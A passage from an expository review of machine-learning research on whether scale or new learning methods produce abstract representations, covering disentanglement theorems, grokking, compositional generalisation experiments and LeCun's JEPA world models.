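Solomonoff's method works because it gives short programs more weight. The no-free-lunch theorems describe a world in which this extra weight doesn't help. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state a version by David Wolpert, in which every learner gets 50 per cent of the unseen items right when its results are averaged over all possible ways of giving items one of two labels. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of a red circle and a blue circle and must now label two squares. There are four ways to label the squares. Whatever the learner answers, and however much computation it uses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last.

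But the theorem gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings are random, so they can barely be compressed. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks are biased towards compressible data. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even language models with random, untrained weights showed this bias. Image networks also generalised on tables of airline delays and advert clicks rearranged as pictures, although these had no spatial structure for convolution to use.

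This is good evidence against the idea that every subject needs its own purpose-built learner. It is weaker evidence about abstraction, because a general preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily select the feature a person has in mind.

Even the ideal learner has a bias, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the choice of universal computer is the method's only free parameter, and that it changes the error bound by only a constant. That constant is harmless with endless data but can be decisive with only a few examples. If the language makes the right program 1,000 bits longer, the bound on total error rises by about 700. Sample efficiency therefore depends heavily on this constant, and the theory gives little indication of how large it is for a real network.

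### Two codes for the same data

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more specific theorem about unlabelled data, such as pictures without captions. If independent hidden factors, such as colour and shape, generate the pictures, no method without inductive biases can recover these factors from the pictures alone.

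Suppose the four coloured shapes are equally common. A network with the original arrangement and a network with the squares swapped both use each of the four codes a quarter of the time, and both can reconstruct every picture, so the pictures give no reason to prefer one network to the other.

For continuous factors, the proof uses a rotation. If two independent factors, a and b, have the same bell-shaped distribution, their scatter plot is round, so turning it by 45 degrees leaves the distribution unchanged. But the new coordinates, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each mix both factors. A generator that takes these coordinates and reverses the rotation before drawing will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. If the factors have other distributions, one can stretch each separately until it is bell-shaped, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Infinitely many rotations work, so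 infinitely many wrong sets of factors fit the data perfectly.

A plain rotation doesn't affect the result of the decoder test. It keeps parallel arrows parallel, so a linear decoder would still work in new conditions. The theorem concerns disentanglement, a stricter property in which each coordinate of the code follows just one factor. A twist, which turns points further from the centre through a larger angle, can break abstraction. It leaves the distribution of the round scatter unchanged, but the arrows for one factor are no longer parallel. Because such codes fit the data equally well, a bigger network or a longer training run can't help to choose between them.

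Locatello and colleagues tested how far existing biases went in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images. All the models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The six training methods differed in how they pushed those numbers to vary independently. The researchers ran each method at six strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

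Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good models. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat random settings on another only 59 per cent of the time. Models with higher scores didn't reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples. Because every model used the same convolutional architecture, the experiment can't show whether larger networks would have done better.

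### Signals that separate the codes

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that observing one extra variable for each picture, such as its time, the preceding picture or a class label, can be enough to recover the factors. The distribution of the factors has to change with this variable, and the factors have to be independent of each other at each of its values.

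Suppose colour varies a lot and shape only a little in the morning, and the reverse in the afternoon. A scatter plot of the two then forms a long ellipse along the colour axis in the morning and along the shape axis in the afternoon. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees would tilt both ellipses, so the new coordinates would be correlated within each period, which rules out the rotated code. The proof shows that the factors can be recovered up to a separate transformation of each and, in some cases, a linear mixture.

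Other researchers have found different ways around the impossibility theorem. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) gives mild conditions under which dependence across time or space is enough to identify the factors. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, restricted how the factors can combine instead of adding a signal. They assumed that each factor influences the result independently, which removes several known ambiguities. This restriction is a bias in the learner, whereas a time stamp is extra data, and the impossibility theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

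In text, the next token provides a training signal. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treat text as the product of hidden concepts. They show that, under certain conditions, the last layer of a next-token predictor is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts, given the text so far. One condition is that the passage and its next token nearly determine the concepts. The proof also assumes enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and successful optimisation. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether present methods can meet those assumptions at a practical scale.

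Learning several tasks can separate the codes too. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) scrambled five hidden variables into a code of nearly 200 dimensions and trained networks to answer yes-or-no questions about the variables. A network trained on one question represented only the answer, along a single line. With two questions, a flat, two-dimensional abstract code began to appear. With at least as many questions as variables, the representation became fully abstract, and a decoder trained on half of the possible cases worked on the other half. Results were similar with reinforcement learning, and when only a fraction of the questions were closely related to the variables.

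Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, proved that every setting of the weights that minimises the loss has a perfect abstraction score under three conditions: the labels are the hidden variables themselves, training penalises large weights, and the inputs are either uncorrelated or already partly aligned with the labels. Two hidden units per variable are enough, so network size is hardly an obstacle. But someone has to supply labels for exactly the variables that the network should abstract.

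Real data supply many of these signals. Video frames are ordered in time, robots can record their actions, and ordinary text contains a vast number of implicit tasks. If such signals determine the same factors for every learner, separately trained networks should learn similar representations, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. However, these theorems are about variables, and it is much less clear that the same signals would determine a rule.

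### How an abstract code forms during training

Most of these proofs describe a network that has finished learning. In July 2026 Yang and colleagues published an exact solution for the whole course of training, in a simplified network whose units add up their inputs without transforming the sum. They separate the differences between the four coloured shapes into components. The signal for shape separates squares from circles, whatever their colour. The noise separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. If ν is the strength of the noise divided by the strength of the signal, the abstraction score for shape is:

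α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The original arrangement has no noise and scores 1. Swapping the squares makes noise and signal equal, which gives 0. If training continues indefinitely, the score approaches:

α∞ = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

Here νx is the ratio in the inputs, and νy is the ratio in the targets, the outputs the network should learn to produce. When the inputs make all four items equally distinct, νx is 1. If νy is 1/4, the final score is 1/3. Noise-free targets would give a perfect score, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem.

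The score can rise much higher before it reaches that final value, depending on the starting weights. While the weights are small, signal and noise both grow exponentially, each at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In this example, the noise grows at a quarter of the signal's rate. If both start at 0.0001 in the model's units, the noise is only about 0.002 when the signal reaches 1, and the score is 0.996. Growth then slows as the network fits the targets, the noise partly catches up, and the score falls towards one third.

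This early phase distinguishes rich from lazy learning. In the rich regime, small starting weights leave the hidden features almost unformed, so the network learns the structure that inputs and targets share most strongly well before it learns the noise. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the highest score approaches 1 and the network stays near it for longer, so the score may look permanently perfect in any practical run. In the lazy regime, the features start large, so the network skips the exponential phase and the signal never gets far ahead of the noise. In the lazy limit, the score never rises above its final value, which is one third in this example.

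In this model, gradient descent favours the solution that generalises, provided that the starting weights are small and the signal outweighs the combined noise in inputs and targets. This runs against Sutton's complaint that nothing in gradient descent favours such a solution. Choosing smaller starting weights changes the learning algorithm without requiring a larger network. Longer training can lower the score after its peak, although it helps in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

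When the targets are more abstract than the inputs, adding layers raises the network's final score, but never above the score of the targets. In the example, where the targets score 0.6, going from one hidden layer to six would raise the final score from 0.33 to 0.53.

Yang and colleagues tested the main predictions on small image networks. The highest score fell as the starting weights grew, and the final score rose with depth. When units transform their sums with the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Very noisy inputs can then ruin the code even if the targets are clean. The researchers conjecture that this dependence on inputs suits next-token prediction, where the targets are noisy because the next word is partly random. They have no exact solution for deep networks whose units transform their sums,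 which include all current large language models.

### Whether present methods have enough bias

The theorems rule out the most extreme version of the case for compute, in which a large enough learner finds the right factors from unlabelled examples with no helpful bias or further signal. Gwern's hypothesis is less extreme, since it assumes a scalable architecture and an enormous variety of data. LeCun can't infer from the theorems that the field needs a new objective, because transformers, gradient descent and ordinary text already carry biases and signals of the kind the theorems require.

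Nobody can yet calculate how much longer the right program is for a transformer than for a better learner, or how much data would make up for the difference. If the difference is small compared with the available data, scale will probably make up for it. For some abstractions, though, the data may never distinguish between the candidate programs, and then only different data or a different bias will help.

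## Experiments that keep the learning method and add data, size or training time

Experimenters can use small synthetic tasks to test directly whether added resources produce an abstraction. They write the rule that generates the data, so they know the right abstraction in advance. They then keep the learning method fixed, add data, units or training steps, and check whether the network's answers and internal activity come to match the rule. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the rules behind it.

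### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was modular, so the numbers wrap around. Modulo 97, for example, the number after 96 is 0. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn only from the equations that 5 comes after 4.

In one run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these entries right in under 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on that half came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. The researchers named this late generalisation grokking. The network, data and update rule stayed the same throughout, so extra training alone took the network from memorising to generalising.

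Extra training could also make up for missing data. One table listed the results of combining reorderings of five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of this table, removing one percentage point raised the number of steps it needed to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 per cent of the table to 25 would take five to eight times as many steps. But for the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within its training budget, even with 95 per cent of that formula's table. A longer run might have worked, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

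### The method inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places every number on a circle and adds by rotation.

The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7. One seventh of a turn is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These add up to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn. That is the angle for 2, which is correct because 9 is 2 more than 7.

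The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself. If w is one seventh of a turn, its middle layers combine two numbers a and b with a school trigonometry formula, and use a similar one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, this gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The last layer then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. A second set of angles, which go round the circle twice as fast, widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others.

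| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at single speed | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at double speed | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers, any single speed would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, so the network needs several speeds. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five. Removing those five from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved performance slightly.

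This code is abstract, because 5 has the same angles whatever the network adds to it. It also formed gradually. The network memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It then developed the rotation method between that point and pass 9,400, while its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. The loss dropped suddenly only after that, as the memorised answers faded. A flat test loss therefore doesn't prove that more training has no effect.

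*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different internal mechanisms for modular addition. One-layer transformers used only a few speeds, whereas plain fully connected networks used about half as many speeds as there were numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of speeds to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which lucky starting weights determine what develops.

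### Weight decay and a faster update rule

Weight decay is a small addition to the update rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once a network has memorised its training data, the loss changes its weights very little, but weight decay still pushes it towards solutions with smaller weights, such as the rotation method, which needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Their division network generalised without it, but took nearly a million steps. They also found that random noise in training helps, so the noise from training on small random batches may have partly substituted for weight decay in that network.

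Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay in grokking to the overall size of the weights. As this size increases, the training loss falls and then stays flat, while the loss on unseen data falls and then rises again. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly while its weights are still far above the size at which it generalises best. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, connects grokking to memorisation and regularisation more generally, through changes in the singular values of the weights (numbers that measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions).

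Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, shortened the delay by changing the update rule further. Their hypothesis was that the part of the gradient that fluctuates quickly leads to memorisation, while the part that changes slowly leads to generalisation. Their rule therefore boosts the slow part:

ĝ(t) = g(t) + λ × (average of the last 100 gradients)

Here g(t) is the ordinary gradient at step t, ĝ(t) is its replacement, and λ was 5 in the best runs. On multiplication modulo 97, the ordinary rule took 39,890 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on unseen entries, and the new rule took 2,940. Switching to the new rule only after the network had memorised its data reduced the total to 1,920 steps. Combining the new rule with weight decay made grokking about 50 times faster than the ordinary rule when measured in steps, but only about 20 times faster in running time because each step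 took longer.

More compute was enough to produce the abstraction, but a few lines of code removed most of the need for that extra compute. This result probably exaggerates what better update rules could do elsewhere. The researchers chose tasks with a long delay between memorising and generalising, and the rule would save much less compute on tasks with hardly any delay. Power and colleagues saw the delay mainly when training data were barely sufficient.

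### SCAN and the early failures on new combinations

A table of sums follows one rule, but language and most practical tasks require people to combine many familiar parts in new ways, an ability called compositional generalisation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others had argued since the 1980s that neural networks could not do this systematically.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested 180 versions of recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around left twice", each paired with the right sequence of actions. When they trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested on the rest, the best version scored 99.8 per cent. One network scored about 93 per cent after training on only 4 per cent of the commands.

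The networks did much worse when the test differed systematically from the training. After training on commands that needed at most 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8 per cent of commands that needed more actions right. It had a single layer of 50 units and was far smaller than the best network on the random test, so a shortage of units was probably not the main problem. In another test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of combinations. The networks then failed badly on commands such as "jump twice".

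This may not have been a fair test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised biases that existed in their training set. The data were consistent with "jump" being a special word that always stood alone. People assume it behaves like other verbs because they have used language for years. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks did better, but their errors were still unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

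Early attempts to fix such failures with scale had mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) tested networks on turning questions into database queries. More data kept helping, but new combinations stayed difficult at every training-set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study by Qiu and colleagues that varied the size of pretrained language models on similar tasks. Larger models trained further on the task generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when they learned from examples in the prompt instead, but smaller models with the further training still beat them.

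### When adding data and size works

Plain fully connected networks did much better in a more controlled experiment. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks from a stock of modules, each a set of weights for a tiny network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. For each task, they picked a few modules, multiplied each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and added them up to get the weights of a single tiny network. The learner received an input and a description of the task, and had to give the same outputs as that network. Taking 16 modules three at a time gives 560 combinations, before counting the different strengths.

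The researchers withheld between 12.5 and 99 per cent of the tasks from training and used networks ranging from roughly 100,000 weights to 10 million or more. Networks that trained on more tasks did better on the withheld ones. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the share needed fell. With enough data, larger networks also did consistently better, although they could memorise more.

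With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained essentially all the variation in the correct outputs when the description named the modules, even if it did so in words. They explained 95 to 98 per cent when the description was scrambled or consisted only of examples. Results were good but weaker on a second set of tasks, in which the learner had to choose the best moves on a grid for different mixtures of preferences. Accuracy on new mixtures was 92 per cent with simple descriptions and 82 to 84 per cent with scrambled ones.

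To look for an abstract code, Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to read the modules and their strengths from the network's hidden activity on the training tasks, then tested it on withheld tasks, much like the cross-condition test. In networks that generalised, the decoder explained 90 to 99 per cent of the variation. In networks that failed, deeper layers had lost this information even when the input gave it explicitly. This is some of the most direct evidence that more data and size, with no change in method, can produce abstract representations.

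They also proved that a network with this kind of solution can approximate any of these task families using a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially more capacity. This makes Gwern's argument about lookup tables precise. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find this smaller solution, so the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

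The choice of training tasks mattered as well as their number.

| Training tasks | Performance on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Random or balanced selection | Good |
| A few modules appear much more often than the rest | Good |
| Some modules appear in only one task each | Noticeably worse |
| One module never appears | Poor |
| Two groups of modules never appear together | Poor |

When two groups of modules never mix, different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data, so no learner of any size can identify the right set from that data. The "jump" test in SCAN resembles the case where each module appears in only one task, which may be part of why it was so hard.

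### More examples or more variety

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied the amount of data separately from its variety. They trained a standard convolutional network to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, and tested it on combinations it had never seen. Training on four times as many images of the same combinations did little to narrow the gap in accuracy between familiar and unseen combinations. Accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on the unseen ones.

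This failure counts less against scale because the two properties always went together in the training data. Each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one pair, as in a training set of only red circles and blue squares. Better evidence comes from a test in which each value appeared in two of its three possible pairs, so the data did distinguish the properties. Accuracy on unseen pairs still dropped by 27 to 95 per cent for many properties, although a few, such as orientation in one dataset, hardly suffered. The researchers had used the test results to choose the best point in training, which favours the networks.

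More variety did help. When the training set covered less than about 10 per cent of the possible pairs, the networks learned misleading features. Between about 25 and 75 per cent, a decoder trained on all pairs could read both properties perfectly, but the networks got only 60 to 80 per cent of unseen pairs right. Above 75 per cent, the code for a red circle came close to a code for "red" plus a code for "circle", and accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90 per cent on most datasets. The networks needed this much variety to form a nearly additive code, but Uselis and colleagues proved that once a code is perfectly additive, two pairs per value can be enough for a classifier to handle all the others.

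In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned a third of the commands that its vocabulary allowed, and it generalised to the others far better when the vocabulary was larger. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it learned 60 commands and succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the rest. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it learned 16 and succeeded on 29 per cent of the rest. Since the vocabulary and the number of learned commands grew together, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the number of examples.

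### A threshold in the number of tasks

Below a certain level of variety, more training can even make a network generalise worse. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed this with transformers that learned from examples in their prompts. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consisted of eight input numbers, x, and one output:

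y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The transformer saw up to 16 examples of a task and predicted each output from the examples before it. During training, the hidden list always came from a fixed collection of M lists.

A network can handle this by memorising all M lists and working out which of them best fit the examples. This gives the lowest possible training loss but fails on new lists. The network can instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples and works for any list.

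With up to about 64 lists, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. As the number of lists rose, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, giving it more examples without adding lists made it more like the memoriser and worse on new tasks. Above that threshold, more examples made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

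A bigger network didn't necessarily help either. The threshold for a smaller transformer was only 2,048 to 4,096 lists, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it, probably because the extra capacity made it easier to memorise more tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat, and training the small transformer for four times as long didn't change the threshold. Redhardt and colleagues found that size consistently helps, but their networks had sufficient data, so size may help only once the training tasks are varied enough.

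When Raventós and colleagues increased the hidden list from 8 numbers to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, to roughly 65,000 tasks, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. A network can therefore learn a general method from a tiny fraction of the possible tasks.

### From toy tasks to large models

Because these experiments change one factor at a time and have a known right answer, they can show what caused a network to generalise. Their results may not carry over to large models, mainly because the experimenters controlled which combinations the networks saw, and nobody has that control over text and images from the internet. Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, and found that many plausible pairs of adjective and noun, such as "melted apple", appeared rarely or never. Raventós and colleagues note that it's unclear how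 to divide a body of text into tasks, so nobody can say whether a language model's training data are above the threshold.

Another problem with the grokking experiments is that the small networks train repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, while developers of large models often use each piece of text only once. Nanda and colleagues also caution that their network solved one task with one circuit, whereas larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

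Some evidence from image generators suggests that the findings about combinations carry over. Redhardt and colleagues asked four generators for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes, and trained decoders to read the requested parts from the models' hidden activity. The models succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose parts were easier to decode, and differences in how easily the parts could be decoded accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success. This is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the generators with more data or weights.

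The result about groups of modules that never mix is safer to generalize than the successes, because it doesn't depend on network size.

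## Experiments that change the learning method

More data, units and training steps often fix the failures of a given learning method, but some failures remain. LeCun thinks the shortcomings of language models are among those that remain. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to work on an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. Experiments with new methods can test such views, but only if the old and new methods get the same data, the same compute and equally careful tuning. Few comparisons meet all three conditions, and a gain in a small network may disappear in a large one.

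### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun objects mainly to the training target. A model trained to predict the exact pixels of a video is penalized for every misplaced leaf, even though nobody could have predicted where the leaves would be. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such details with the path of a moving object, which is predictable and usually more important. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts representations instead of pixels, so it can leave out the unpredictable details. He wants to use it to build a world model, a learned model of how the world changes that a system can use to plan its actions.

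The video version, V-JEPA, trains on clips with large parts hidden. An encoder turns the visible patches into a representation. A second encoder, which is a slowly changing copy of the first, processes the complete clip and supplies the target. A predictor then receives the first encoder's output, along with the positions of the hidden patches, and tries to match the target:

loss = | p(f(visible patches), positions) − f̄(clip) |

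Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, f̄ is the copy, and the loss covers only the hidden patches. If the representation includes the position of every leaf, the predictor will get those positions wrong and the loss will rise. Training therefore favours representations that keep predictable information.

Taken to an extreme, the same pressure leads the encoder to give every clip the same pattern. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse. *MA-JEPA* (2026) describes two remedies: treating the two encoders differently, or adding a penalty for collapsed representations.

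V-JEPA treats the encoders differently. Gradient descent changes f and p but never f̄. Instead, the copy's weights, θ̄, drift towards the encoder's weights, θ, by a small fraction at each step, starting at about 0.2 per cent:

θ̄ ← 0.998 θ̄ + 0.002 θ

The encoder therefore can't lower the loss directly by making the target easier to predict. This works in practice but isn't guaranteed to. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) cut their training schedule short because the encoders partly collapse when the learning rate gets too small.

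Other versions use penalties to prevent collapse. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) mentions VICReg, which penalises units that stop varying or that vary together, and LeJEPA, which pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Collapsed codes are all the same point, so they can't have that distribution.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem about LeJEPA by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero. They considered worlds in which hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed, change over time by a fixed rule plus random noise. They proved that LeJEPA recovers these variables up to a rotation if they have a bell-shaped distribution, and that the guarantee holds for no other distribution. A rotation doesn't affect the decoder test, so the resulting code would be abstract. This is consistent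 with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the order of events provides information that isolated pictures lack.

The researchers then tried the method on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the arm had explored its positions evenly, the learned code accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the true joint angles. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, which kept it in a narrow range of positions, the figure never exceeded 50 per cent. The learning method was the same in both cases, so learning with the new objective still depends on varied data.

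### Testing the new target on physics

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA with a technique from research on infants. They showed it pairs of videos that differed in one event. In the possible video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the impossible one it never reappears. They measured the model's surprise as the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from the actual frames. V-JEPA got a pair right if its surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

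V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys test, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which trains similarly but predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers matched neither data nor compute. VideoMAEv2 had different training videos and a somewhat different prediction task. The language models were much larger and had learned from more data, mostly text. They also produce only text, so the researchers had to ask them which video was impossible. For every method and physical property, the researchers chose the length of preceding video that gave the best score, which probably inflates all the scores. They acknowledge that pixel predictors and language models might still be able to learn physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also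 now several generations old.

Some separate evidence supports LeCun's choice of target. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study that used decoders on several video models and found that training to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, made their representations informative about actions.

Comparisons within the V-JEPA family were better controlled. A model with 115 million weights still scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys. Most of the training video came from a collection of tutorials that would take 15 years to watch. When the researchers cut the collection to 128 hours and repeated it to keep compute constant, the model still got more than 70 per cent of pairs right for each property. The type of video had a larger effect. A model trained only on short clips of simple movements, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

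Size mattered more when the models scored videos one at a time. In the table, the error is the chance that a randomly chosen possible video gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen impossible one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The smaller model had about 300 million weights, and the larger one roughly twice as many.

| Property | Smaller V-JEPA | Larger V-JEPA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
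| Objects don't vanish | 40.0% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Objects keep their shape | 41.8% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Objects move on continuous paths | 41.6% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

So the new objective seems to have made the ability possible, and a larger network then raised it to a human level on this test. But both models learned mainly about single objects. The smaller V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on tests of collisions or of whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be too rare in the training videos, or that learning about them may require a hierarchical JEPA or a chance to act on objects.

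*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result on IntPhys2, a harder test with moving shadows, moving cameras and more natural obstructions.

| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from cameras worn by children | 50% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
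| VideoMAE (predicts pixels) | 472 hours from cameras worn by children | 53% |
| People | | 96% |

Neither the new target nor over 10,000 times as much video made a noticeable difference. An abstract code for "objects don't vanish" should still work when the lighting or camera angle changes, so V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on the original test probably overstated how abstract its code was. Su and colleagues caution that average surprise is a noisy measure that might hide some knowledge. They suspect that learning physics requires data about actions as well as images, and probably better architectures.

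### Scaling up JEPA

LeCun's colleagues have also been scaling up his proposal, so it is not an alternative to compute. To build V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues scaled up V-JEPA in stages and tracked its average accuracy on six tasks, such as recognising actions. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 percentage point. Going from 300 million to 1 billion weights added 1.5, and training for almost three times as many steps added 0.8. Sharper and longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points and the final accuracy to 88.2 per cent. The returns were steady but modest, and the experiment did not scale up a rival training objective for comparison.

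V-JEPA 2 gave better evidence of transfer by applying what it had learned to robotics. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-weight predictor on under 62 hours of robot video to learn how each action changes the representation of the scene. To plan, the system compares possible actions and picks those whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Robot arms in two laboratories used the system to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, although none of the training video came from those laboratories.

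In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues took this much further at Meta. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute increased, and it was a good guide to success at planning. In simulation, only predictors trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could solve object-manipulation tasks. Predictors with 2 billion weights or more kept the gripper closed after grasping something, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

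This scaling worked with the improved encoder from V-JEPA 2.1 but not with the one from V-JEPA 2. Compute and algorithms were therefore complements here, since extra compute helped only with the better representation. However, the encoder stayed the same at every predictor size, so the scaling law describes how well a larger network predicts changes within a given representation. It doesn't show that the representation itself becomes more abstract with scale.

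AMI Labs has less to show so far. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at its launch, before it had a product or any research results of its own. LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had already published VL-JEPA, which handles images and text. With 1.6 billion weights, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-weight models of its kind at understanding images while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which mainly saves test-time compute. In October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero made the bolder claim that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*.

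### An image-only method that caught up with scale

LeCun also co-authored one of the better-controlled experiments on whether a learning method's apparent advantage lasts. It concerns CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. Networks trained with CLIP had long been better than image-only networks at helping a language model answer questions about pictures. Many researchers attributed this to the captions, but the image-only networks had usually trained on far fewer and less varied pictures.

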